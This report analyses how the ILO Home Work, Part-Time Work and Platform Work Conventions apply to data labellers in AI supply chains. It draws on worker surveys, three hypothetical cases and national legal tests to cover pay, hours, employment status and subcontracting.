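# ILO Standards for Home Work, Part-Time Work and Platform Work Applied to Data Labellers in AI Supply Chains

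## Who labels data for AI developers, and how an ILO standard becomes law

Data labelling is the work of attaching human judgements to data so that an AI system can learn from them or its makers can test it. A labeller may trace the outline of a pedestrian in a photograph, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write down how a good accountant would check a balance sheet. AI developers, the companies that train the models, employ few labellers directly. They buy the work from vendors, which may be online platforms or outsourcing firms with offices, and some vendors pass part of it to smaller subcontractors. Labellers live in many countries. Many work from home, and many cannot predict their weekly hours.

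Three treaties of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, are relevant to such work. The ILO adopted the Home Work Convention (No. 177) in June 1996 for people who do paid work at home, or in another place of their choosing, to an employer's specification. It is meant to bring their treatment as close as possible to that of other wage earners. The Part-Time Work Convention (No. 175), of June 1994, is meant to give part-time workers the same basic protections as comparable full-time workers, and proportionate pay and benefits. The Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193), of 12 June 2026, is the first international labour standard for work that digital platforms organise. It sets minimum protections for platform workers, whether they deliver meals or label data online.

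All three treaties impose duties on governments, not companies. The protections a labeller can get from them depend on which intermediaries are between the labeller and the AI developer, and on whether the states concerned have ratified and implemented the treaties.

### What labellers do

Annotation is the oldest part of the job. Labellers draw boxes and outlines around objects in images, transcribe and tag speech, or mark the intent of a sentence. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) that the work could mean spending a whole day zooming in on crime scene photographs to trace the wounds of the dead. Images like these are used to teach a generative model to write an autopsy report.

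In *If AI Had An Off Switch, Would You Use it?*, Rani cites Paola Tubaro, a researcher at the French research centre CNRS, who observes that large language models have created new forms of labelling in which workers rank outputs and write prompts. In the usual ranking method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The AI developer trains a separate model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement in which Anthropic lists the tasks it buys for its Claude models: choosing preferred outputs, grading outputs against a broad range of criteria, and adversarial testing, in which a labeller tries to make the model produce something harmful.

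Much of the newer demand is for professionals. A developer can check a model's code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI developers pay people in those trades to write one. Katya, a former journalist who spoke under a pseudonym for 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), joined several hundred people on such a project at Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed every criterion that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Her next job was to score conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Other labellers record themselves debugging code or switching between applications so that AI agents can learn to plan such work, according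 to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). The same body of law has to cover both specialist work, which can pay $100 an hour or more according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026), and the annotation that Kanyugi described, which generally pays a few dollars.

### One order, from the AI developer to the labeller

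Suppose an AI developer needs 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers ranked in English, Hindi and Tagalog within six weeks. Each step in this hypothetical order follows documented practice.

The AI developer signs a service contract with a vendor, writes the guidelines on what makes an answer good, sets the delivery date and agrees a price, perhaps per accepted ranking. It has many vendors to choose from. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, found at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher. Vendors have much less choice of clients, and a single client can bring in between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. When Google ended its contract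 with the vendor Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30 per cent of its revenue. US labellers on the project had won a raise a year earlier. Google cited efficiency and said that new suppliers would take over the work.

The vendor then finds workers. An outsourcing firm assigns the work to office staff who have employment contracts with it. A platform posts the tasks to registered workers who have accepted its terms as independent contractors. A recruiter may also connect workers with the vendor. Katya first saw an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor. Mercor sent the contract, ran the background check and required monitoring software on her computer. The vendor sets the rate for each task or hour, within the limits of what the AI developer pays it. It also decides who stays on the project, usually by checking their work against the developer's guidelines.

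If the vendor lacks Hindi speakers, it can pass the Hindi share of the order to a subcontractor under a separate contract. The price is lower because the vendor keeps a margin, but the guidelines and deadline stay more or less as the AI developer set them. Evidence on this tier is limited and comes mostly from people's descriptions, because few of the contracts are public. At a consultation on Africa for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, participants said that several layers of subcontracting made it hard for workers to find out who was responsible for their wages, grievances or mental health.

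The AI developer sets the instructions, the deadline and the maximum price, but the labeller's contract, if there is one, is only with the party directly above them in the supply chain. Anthropic's statement that its platforms "are responsible for engaging and managing data workers" is typical of how developers describe this arrangement. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) is more critical, arguing that outsourcing lets AI producers escape any responsibility for managing workers, supervising them and setting their wages while keeping the benefit of their work. Both descriptions fit what happened to Katya, whose managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". The project, which she had been counting on to pay for a deposit on a flat, stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

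Some AI developers are more directly involved in the work than this. Microsoft hosts a crowdsourcing system to which vendors such as Appen and Clickworker connect. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of the vendor Scale AI. Silva argues that a developer that part-owns its supplier will find it harder to deny responsibility for what happens there.

### Cases A, B and C

This report uses three imaginary labellers to test each legal rule on the same facts. They live in the Philippines, Kenya and India. According to GIZ, workers from these countries dominate the lower-paid end of the market.

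| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Philippines | Kenya | India |
| Place of work | Her home | The vendor's office in Nairobi | Her home |
| Contract | A platform's online terms, which call her an independent contractor | A five-month employment contract with an outsourcing firm, for 20 hours a week | A spoken agreement with a subcontractor, nothing in writing |
| Pay | A sum for each task the platform accepts | An hourly wage, monthly | A sum for each batch the subcontractor accepts |
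| Chain above her | Platform, AI developer | Outsourcing firm, AI developer | Subcontractor, vendor, AI developer |

Case A is the best documented. Scale AI told SOMO that workers on its Remotasks platform are "independent contractors who choose when and how much they work" and that it pays them by the task. Silva also cites a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times into Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving division through Scale AI. The arrangement is also common elsewhere. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes workers who enter microtask platforms as independent "work providers".

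For Case B, GIZ reports that outsourcing firms mostly hire on short-term contracts, and that some firms in Kenya time those contracts to end before the worker qualifies for regular benefits. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) obtained such contracts through workers' requests for their own data under European privacy law. The Kenyan evidence covers the length of contracts, not weekly hours. Case B's 20-hour week is an assumption, chosen so that the case includes a worker to whom Convention 175 could apply.

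Case C combines several findings. GIZ found that many workers had no written terms and that subcontracting had left them outside national labour law. The Egyptian study reports microtask work in corporate facilities, informal premises and homes. The number of labellers who share all the features of Case C is unknown.

Some vendors are hard to place in just one of these types. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, while GIZ lists it among the platforms. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot that offers labelling tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities, so the ride-hailing company is also a labelling vendor. The classification matters legally because Convention 193 applies only where a "digital labour platform" organises or facilitates the work.

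### How many labellers there are

No reliable worldwide count of labellers appears to exist. The most careful estimate, by Oxford Economics, covers only the United States. It puts the number of people who earned money from labelling there in 2024 at about 200,000 ("nearly" in the report's summary, "more than" in its main text), plus 9,000 full-time jobs. Oxford Economics combined data from Scale AI with its own estimate of the size of the US market, $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, and adjusted the result for people who work on several platforms. The estimate therefore relies on one vendor's records to represent the whole industry, and that vendor hosts the report on its website.

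The same economists put the world market at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion, about three times the American one. Multiplying the American headcount by three gives about 600,000 labellers. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because a dollar of revenue pays for more hours of labour in Nairobi than in California.

Vendors' own workforce figures depend on whether they count available or active workers. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but only about 30,000 are active each week, according to 凤凰网, well under one per cent of the network. Amazon advertises over 500,000 workers on its crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, but this figure also counts available workers rather than active ones.

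Counting by employer is also unreliable for other reasons. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that do labelling or content moderation on the continent, and lists one of them, Africashore, as having 3,047,956 employees, which cannot be right. Its figure of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria looks like the parent group's worldwide headcount. According to the study, official statistics miss some labellers because they have contracts as "customer service representatives" and label data between other duties. A census that asks for a person's main occupation would also overlook most of the 914 US labellers whom Oxford Economics surveyed, all on a Scale AI platform, because 94 per cent had other professional or academic activities.

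Writers often cite a much larger figure alongside these, the World Bank's 2023 estimate that between 154 and 435 million people do online gig work. Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, and Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a US-based workers' rights organisation, both cite the range as the size of the whole platform workforce. But the World Bank was counting people who take remote jobs over the internet, including programmers, designers and translators. Labellers on platforms are a small part of that total, which excludes office employees like the worker in Case B.

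### From a vote in Geneva to a duty on a firm

ILO standards are either Conventions or Recommendations. A Convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. A Recommendation is guidance that goes through the same drafting and voting, but states do not ratify it and it is not binding, as the ILO's training centre, ITCILO, explains. Most of the recent Recommendations add detail to a Convention. No. 184 accompanies the Home Work Convention, and No. 182 accompanies the Part-Time Work Convention.

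The International Labour Conference, which meets every year, adopts ILO standards. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. Under the usual procedure, described in the ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019), the Conference discusses a draft in two successive years and then needs a two-thirds majority to adopt it. Convention 193 took longer. According to Vogt, a 2022 meeting of experts ended without conclusions amid employer opposition, and the first Conference discussion, in 2025, settled little beyond definitions and scope. The Conference adopted the convention in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as reported in Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it. The US vote is awkward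 for labellers, since 20 of the 30 vendors on Silva's list have their headquarters in the United States.

Voting for a Convention commits a government to very little. Under the ILO Constitution, every member must bring a new Convention before its competent authority, normally the parliament, within a year of the end of the session, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. For Convention 193, the deadlines are June and December 2027. The parliament may decline to ratify, in which case the state only has to send the ILO periodic reports on its law and practice and on what is delaying ratification.

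If parliament consents, the government registers its ratification with the ILO. A state cannot make reservations, which would let it opt out of parts of a Convention, although some Conventions allow it to exclude certain groups of workers. Convention 193 comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any state before June 2027. Conventions 175 and 177 are already in force for the minority of ILO members that have ratified them.

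Ratification obliges a state to put the treaty into effect at home. In many countries this means a new statute or regulation. In others, ratified treaties become part of national law automatically, and judges can use them where a statute is silent or unclear. Even then, a worker may have little legal basis to sue, because most of the duties fall on the government. Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is typical: "Each Member shall require digital labour platforms to inform digital platform workers" about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them, where "Member" means a state. The Philippines would have to ratify the Convention and then, most likely, pass a law or issue a regulation before the treaty required the platform in Case A to give the labeller this information.

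Some states copy a Convention's rules into their own statutes without ratifying it. Firms then have the same duties under national law, but the ILO cannot hold the state to the Convention.

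## What studies show about labellers' place of work, hours, status and pay

The first test of whether a labeller can be covered is place of work under Convention 177, hours under Convention 175, and a platform's involvement under Convention 193. Since 2025, researchers and unions have asked labellers a good deal about their hours and pay, but much less about where they work and what contract they hold.

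### Who answered the surveys

The most detailed survey is an American one, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, released on 30 September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a union for staff and contractors of Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. People with a grievance and people on Google projects are probably over-represented.

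How a study recruits its respondents makes a large difference to its findings. In the union's survey, 45 per cent of respondents had no other job, whereas nearly all the Americans whom Oxford Economics reached through Scale AI had other occupations.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. Respondents were invited through a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective and were not paid for answering. Most had at least four years' experience, so the sample leans towards people who have made labelling their occupation.

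WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a smaller Kenyan survey, with 57 responses. The WageIndicator Foundation, which collects pay data, ran it with the Data Labelers Association, the workers' group whose vice-president is Kanyugi. They reached people through the association's channels. Meta had just ended its contract with the Nairobi vendor Sama, and more than 1,000 workers had lost their jobs, which probably increased the insecurity that respondents reported. Men and women responded in similar numbers, so each percentage for one sex is based on roughly 30 people.

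*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) and *Data Work in Egypt* also describe people on microtask platforms. The first study's Brazilian results appear below.

| Survey | Who answered | Weekly hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 US data workers | 29 paid hours (median) | $15 an hour (median) |
| Wilson and colleagues | 134 data workers in Kenya | 40–60 (commonest answer) | $200–300 a month (commonest answer) |
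| WageIndicator | 57 data workers in Kenya | 45 (average) | About 21,850 shillings a month for women, 26,107 for men (averages) |
| *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* | Platform workers in Brazil | About 15.5 (average) | $112 a month (average) |
| *Data Work in Egypt* | About 700 platform workers | 12.3 (average) | $58.76 a month (average) |

Homeworkers like the woman in Case C could easily be missing from every row. Coverage by country is also uneven. Most research on crowdworkers in the Global South has concentrated on India, according to *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). Hardly anyone was studying Venezuela's labellers when Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, turned to the country. He did so after a colleague noticed how much of the web traffic to data-work platforms came from there, he says in *Julián Posada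 on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026). *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey, but it covers platform workers in general.

### At home, in an office or in an internet café

None of the surveys in the table gives a reliable estimate of the share of labellers who work from home. Wilson and colleagues did not ask whether labellers worked from home. Most evidence on where labellers work comes from reporters and studies of single firms.

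Some labellers work in offices. Sama labels data at physical sites in Kenya and Uganda, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses firms' working conditions. In India, ThePrint visited labelling companies in Noida and Gurugram, near Delhi, and found that many start-ups had moved to remote operations to save on office space and infrastructure. A labeller whose employer does this may become covered by Convention 177 even if her tasks stay the same.

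Platform workers usually provide their own workplace. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, Colombia, told AFP that she labels for five platforms from her home, for between five and 25 US cents a task. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that in Venezuela, relatives, friends and neighbours had come to share platform work. The account holder may therefore be only one of several people doing the work.

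Some data labellers work neither in an office nor at home. Flamman's *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret*, from November 2026, follows a man who teaches AI systems to recognise cars and pedestrians from an internet café in Yaoundé, Cameroon. He can earn less than a dollar for four hours' work, and he has no employment contract.

### How long and how regularly labellers work

In Wilson and colleagues' Kenyan survey, 106 of the 134 respondents worked 30 hours a week or more and only 20 worked fewer than 20. The worker in Case B, who works 20 hours a week, would be unusual in that group. In the platform surveys from Brazil and Egypt, by contrast, short weeks are normal. But most platform workers there are classed as self-employed, and Convention 175 covers employees.

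The Kenyan figures also don't show some part-time jobs, because Wilson and colleagues asked for all the data work a person does in a week. Someone who reported 45 hours may have had several part-time jobs. Kanyugi told WageIndicator of members who held three jobs at once and worked 20-hour days. Some men in that survey reported 229 paid hours in a month.

In the American survey, 45 per cent of respondents described themselves as part-time employees, which is the clearest evidence that some labellers belong to the group Convention 175 covers. Their median wage was $14.60 an hour, about 30 per cent less than the $21 median for full-time employees. The Convention's comparison with full-time workers is meant for examining such differences, but this one does not prove unequal treatment, because the two groups may have worked for different vendors or on different tasks.

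Irregular hours are easier to document than short hours. In the same survey, 85 per cent of respondents said their employer expected them to stay on call when there were no tasks. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, described sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would arrive, while still having targets to meet. Time zones also affect when labellers work, because new tasks appear during the client's working day. More than a quarter of the Brazilian respondents started in the early morning.

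### Employee, contractor or neither

The American survey is also the only one in the table that breaks its results down by legal status. Besides the part-time employees, 36 per cent were full-time employees and 19 per cent were independent contractors, although the figure for contractors is 23 per cent elsewhere in the study. These are the statuses given in workers' contracts or tax papers, and a court might find that some of the contractors are really employees who have been misclassified.

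Someone who sets their own schedule can still be under close control once a task begins, and evidence of that control would be relevant to such a case. About seven in ten respondents had to work to an average estimated time for each task. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Kanyugi recalls having to switch on a device that captured images of him while he worked.

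Employee status does not guarantee much either. GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, hires some raters itself and others through at least seven staffing subcontractors. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, those subcontractors often hire people as temporary staff with no paid holidays, or as contractors with no paid leave at all. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms* summarises an investigation in which workers told the labour-rights group Equidem that firms had hired them project by project, some without any contract. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association treats it as progress that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

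Labellers may not know which company they work for. Wilson and colleagues asked whether people had ever worked directly for a large technology company, with no outsourcing firm or platform in between. Seventy-nine of the 134 said yes, and 51 named OpenAI. These answers seem inconsistent with how AI developers buy this work. Some developers do hire directly, but many respondents may have named the client whose project they were on. A worker who makes that mistake could sue or report the wrong company.

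### Pay after unpaid time

An hourly rate covers only the hours a vendor counts. The effective wage divides what the worker receives by all the hours the work takes:

effective wage = pay received ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

An American labeller who earns the median wage of $15 an hour and works the median 29 paid hours a week makes $435 a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for this time. One former worker on the platform Outlier described tasks with a two-hour limit that paid nothing unless the worker made the AI system misbehave within that time.

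| Hours counted | Total hours | Effective wage |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only | 29 | $15.00 |
| With 3 unpaid hours of waiting | 32 | $13.59 |
| With 8 unpaid hours of waiting | 37 | $11.76 |
| With 8 hours of waiting and one failed two-hour task | 39 | $11.15 |

Three hours of waiting are enough to bring the wage below $13.75, Missouri's minimum in 2025 according to a Telus rater there. The calculation leaves out unpaid training, reported by 26 per cent of respondents, and unpaid qualification tests, reported by 53 per cent, because the survey gives no hours for either. It also combines two medians from slightly different sets of answers, so it describes a plausible worker, not the average one. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own effective pay, 73 per cent believed that it had at times fallen below the minimum wage.

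Time limits can have the same effect on a single task. Another Telus worker explained that if a video takes ten minutes to review and the system allows five, the vendor pays for five, which halves the hourly rate.

In Kenya, women in the WageIndicator survey averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Added to a 45-hour paid week, that would lower hourly pay by about nine per cent. The averages for Brazil and Egypt imply hourly pay of roughly $1.70 and $1.10 respectively. Both estimates are rough, and a minority of respondents with very high figures distorts the Brazilian averages.

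The evidence that labellers earn less than the legal minimum is less clear than campaigners suggest. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) notes that research and press reports often find pay below the minimum in the Global South, but also that pay practices remain opaque. WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men earned at least the Kenyan minimum for similar jobs, although they had no right to it because no minimum wage covers their work. Only two in ten men and no women reached WageIndicator's "living tariff", which covers basic living expenses and the self-employed worker's own costs, such as insurance, internet and electricity.

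Silva's study for SOMO, published in March 2026, looks at pay from the buyers' side. Silva surveyed no workers, and the press reports among the study's public sources tend to record the worst cases. Silva also sought comment from seven companies, including the five big technology firms in the study. Two vendors responded about pay. Appen said that new rates give every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said that its safeguards keep earnings on Remotasks at or above the minimum. Yet the Filipino workers whom Equal Times interviewed in 2025 reported earning less than the minimum on Scale AI work, with no health insurance or paid leave. The accounts might differ only because Scale AI and the workers count different hours. If a platform leaves out waiting time, it could keep a promise to match the minimum wage while the labeller in Case A earns less than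 the minimum for her total hours, including waiting.

Silva traces the pressure on pay partly to the AI developers. Telus lists the loss of major contracts as a business risk and expects large clients to push for lower prices. In India, researchers told BehanBox for *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) that vendors face pressure on contract prices and compete on labour costs. A worker for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a manager of Google projects telling raters at a meeting to reduce their times or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet secured the project.

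### Disturbing images, secrecy and lost accounts

Sixty of the 134 Kenyans surveyed saw graphic content every day, and another 25 saw it every other day. Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between exposure and pay, even among people with similar hours and experience. Half of the sample also moderated social media content, and the survey cannot separate harm from that job and harm from labelling. Labelling alone can also involve long hours of exposure to graphic content. Michael Geoffrey Asia told 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* that he had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for a data labelling company.

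In the United States, 70 per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse or change project, but 11 per cent believed they would lose the job if they refused. One Telus worker, who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured, feared having no tasks left after opting out. Sixty-two per cent said their employer offered no mental health support.

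Non-disclosure agreements make such harm harder to report. The workers who spoke to Equidem said that these agreements stopped them from discussing their conditions. The agreements also make it harder to find another job, as with a Digitive worker who could not describe the work in enough detail for a CV. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) called for limits on agreements that bar workers from talking about their work or organising. Fear of breaking these agreements probably also keeps some workers from answering the surveys.

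Labellers can also lose work suddenly. In the American survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid during the suspension. One Outlier worker received a notice about breaking community guidelines, wrote to support and got what looked like a template reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. Another respondent said a colleague lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and recovered the account two years later. Platforms can also limit work by nationality. *Where does AI come from?* reports that, at the time of its interviews, one platform had capped Venezuelans at ten per cent of the tasks in its international projects.

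Some job losses start with decisions made by companies several steps up the supply chain. After Meta announced its investment in Scale AI, Google, which reportedly supplied about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, said it would stop using the company. Silva records that Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors a month later. Scale AI says there is no evidence of any effect on its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

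### What labellers value

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that many respondents wanted to stay in the work if pay and conditions improved, partly because it was remote and had flexible hours. A third reported a disability, and some said they could not manage a job outside the home. One Telus employee worked while her daughter played and napped because the family could not afford childcare. When asked which benefits they would like, 63 per cent of respondents chose paid wellness time and 51 per cent chose better health insurance.

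Evidence from other regions is similar, though it covers wider groups of workers. Manila Bulletin's *The rise of the independent worker in the platform economy* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of online workers in a Philippine survey preferred working from home. Labour groups dispute the earnings figures in that survey, a draft ILO study (Sinaking, *PHL labor groups dispute ILO findings on riders' earnings*, 2026). An ILO survey of more than 1,000 people on web-based platforms in 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries found that many valued flexibility and extra income. Four in ten of the region's platform workers had no social security or health cover, according to Diario Digital's *Importante grupo de los trabajadores en plataformas digitales de la región* (2025).

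Workers who value flexible hours have not necessarily chosen to give up sick pay, though platforms often treat flexibility as a reason for contractor status. In Egypt, 83 per cent of those surveyed said they took up the work out of financial need. The surveys do not show how many labellers would accept fixed shifts in return for employment rights. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Kinyua complained that others treat labelling as an entry-level or transitional job when people have been doing it for years.

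### Better-paid expert work

Specialist projects have raised the top of the pay scale well above the figures in these surveys. Ekos' *Cuánto se paga por entrenar a la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* gives rates of about $20 an hour in Argentina, $15 in Brazil and Mexico and $10 in Colombia. The article relies partly on information from Outlier, which recruits for this work and has an interest in making it attractive. Even so, Fuentes, who earns a few cents a task in Medellín, would make far less than the Colombian rate unless she completed at least 40 tasks an hour.

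Higher pay has not brought more secure terms. Posada argues that gig-style conditions are spreading to doctors and lawyers. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had recruited biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without degrees. An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when projects are short, as Katya's two-day project at Mercor shows. A specialist who works ten hours in a month at $100 an hour earns $1,000, and no independent survey has yet established how many hours such specialists usually get.

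## The Home Work Convention applied to labelling done from home

Under Article 1 of the ILO's *Home Work Convention, C177, 1996* (1996), someone who labels data at home is a homeworker if she is paid for the work, produces what an employer has specified and is not truly independent. Most home-based labellers easily meet the conditions on place, pay and specification. Independence is harder to judge because the treaty leaves much of the question to national law.

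### Place, pay and specification

A homeworker may work at home or in any other premises she chooses, except the employer's workplace. The man in Yaoundé who labels images in an internet café could therefore be a homeworker. The ILO's *Working from home* (2021) describes a proposal in the drafting debates of 1995 and 1996 to exclude every place under the employer's control. Delegates settled on a narrower exclusion because some farm workers and miners live in compounds that their employers provide.

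The woman in Case B does not meet this test because she works in the vendor's office in Nairobi. An occasional day at home would not make her a homeworker, since Article 1(b) excludes employees who only sometimes work there. She would become one if the vendor closed the office and sent its staff home permanently. The Dutch government once argued that the Convention does not cover telework. The Committee of Experts, the jurists who review how states apply Conventions, replied that it covers permanent telework, full-time or part-time, that does not alternate with office work. The Convention therefore probably does not cover labellers who work at home every Monday and Tuesday, for example, and in the office on other days. Their home days are too regular to be occasional, but they still alternate with office days.

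The Convention's condition on pay excludes relatives who help without being paid. This could affect Venezuelan families who share a platform account. A cousin who receives part of the earnings may meet the condition, but would have trouble proving it if the platform's records name only the account holder.

The work must also result in a product or service that meets the employer's specification, and annotation guidelines are a clear example of such a specification. Some delegates proposed limiting the Convention to products, but withdrew the proposal after others pointed out that homeworkers also do proofreading and secretarial work. It makes no difference who owns the computer, and close supervision does not exclude a labeller from the Convention. Delegates dropped a proposal to cover only unsupervised work after the International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, explained that employers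 can directly control newer forms of home work, including telework.

### When a labeller counts as independent

The women in Cases A and C meet all these conditions, so their coverage depends on the exception. The exception excludes anyone who has "the degree of autonomy and of economic independence" that national laws, regulations or court decisions require of an independent worker. Both are required, so a labeller who has some autonomy because she can log in whenever she likes is still a homeworker if she lacks economic independence.

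An early draft of the exception mentioned only autonomy and unspecified "other conditions". The workers' delegates wanted to include everyone who depended economically on one or more employers, but dropped the proposal when the employers' delegates objected that freelance journalists would qualify. The Conference then added economic independence to the exception. According to the Office, the definition includes people whose status is unclear but who resemble employees more than independent workers.

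The Convention does not define economic independence. If it means having other income, many of the Americans whom Oxford Economics surveyed would be independent, since nearly all had other occupations. It could also mean running a business, with one's own customers and prices. The ILO's 2021 report seems to favour this second meaning, since it treats the inability to sell the finished product or set its price as a homeworker's most important feature. Under the second meaning, a retired teacher who labels five hours a week at a platform's fixed rate is a homeworker, even if she has a comfortable pension. This reading seems closer to the treaty's purpose, because her pension gives her no power to negotiate the rate.

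A platform's terms that call a labeller an independent contractor should not settle whether she is one. The ILO's *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006 (No. 198)* advises states to decide whether someone is an employee mainly from the facts of the work and the pay, whatever the parties call their relationship. It also asks states to combat misclassification, or "disguised employment".

Paragraph 13 of the Recommendation suggests indicators of employment that states could write into their laws. The table applies several of them to Cases A and C, using facts typical of such work.

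| Indicator of employment | Case A, through a platform | Case C, through a subcontractor |
|---|---|---|
| She follows another party's instructions, under its control | Yes: guidelines, time limits and quality checks | Yes for instructions, but perhaps with little supervision |
| She must do the work herself | Usually, as the account is in her name | Unclear |
| She works set hours or must be available | No set hours, but she may have to wait for tasks | No set hours, but each batch has a deadline |
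| The other party provides the tools | Only the software | Probably not |
| The work is her main source of income | Depends on the worker | Depends on the worker |
| She bears no financial risk | No: a rejected task may earn nothing | No: a rejected batch may earn nothing |

Neither woman would be certain to win a claim that she is an employee, but they may not need to, because the test under Convention 177 is whether a worker is independent. Some countries recognise an intermediate group, the "dependent self-employed", who have their own contracts but rely on one or a few clients and work under their direction. Such a person could be a homeworker without being an employee. Two of the indicators also carry less weight for home work, since the Convention applies regardless of who provides the equipment, and flexible hours are common among homeworkers.

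National tests can lead to opposite results on the same facts. Under Italy's Home Work Act of 1973, a homeworker is subordinate rather than independent if she must follow the firm's guidelines on how to do the work and what the result should be. The labeller in Case A would easily qualify as subordinate. Greek law presumes employment when someone has done home work in person, only or mainly for the same employer, for nine consecutive months. A labeller like Oskarina Fuentes, who divides her time among five platforms, might never meet those conditions.

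The ILO also suggests that states could deem certain workers employed or self-employed, after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. A government under pressure from platforms could use this to declare all the platforms' labellers self-employed. Labellers could object that such a rule ignores the facts of their work, but Recommendation 198 is not binding, and the Convention refers to national law.

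American practice shows how a state might argue for excluding home-based labellers from the Convention. The US Social Security Administration (2011) treats some industrial homeworkers as independent contractors, even though their work has to meet a firm's specifications and the firm can reject it. It reasons that any contract with an independent contractor might include such terms. It gives more weight to the firm's lack of control over hours, working conditions and, in many cases, who does the work. The firm also cannot order the person to switch from one piece of work to another.

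The platform in Case A could make a similar argument, since the labeller decides when to log in. The argument is weaker if the platform times each task, photographs her at her desk or forbids her to share the account. Rejections can also give a platform or its clients power over her that an ordinary customer lacks. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, clients commonly admit only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, so a few rejections can cost a worker far more than the pay for those tasks.

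### Platform labellers as homeworkers

The ILO favours applying the Home Work Convention to many platform workers. Its 2021 report treats home-based platform work as a type of home work, alongside telework and the production of goods, and names data annotation for AI as an example. UN News (2021) gave the same example when the report came out, and added that homeworkers are usually classified as independent contractors, which leaves them outside labour law.

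The argument depends on comparing data labellers who work from home with garment workers who sew at home. In both cases, someone else splits the work into pieces, sets the price and decides whether the result is good enough to pay for. The worker pays for the workplace and bears the risk that orders stop. The main difference is that a labelling platform automates most of the splitting, pricing and checking, and can draw on workers anywhere in the world.

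In an ILO survey of 3,500 people on five micro-task platforms, almost nine in ten reported having work rejected or payment refused. Only 12 per cent thought all their rejections were justified. In 2019 the ILO also surveyed 288 online workers in the Philippines, the country of Case A. Twenty-eight per cent said all their clients required them to be available at specific hours, and another 46 per cent said some did. About two-thirds had at least one client who monitored their working hours. The Philippine survey covered many kinds of online work, so its results cannot be assumed to apply to labellers. They still cast doubt on the idea that Filipino online workers generally control their own time.

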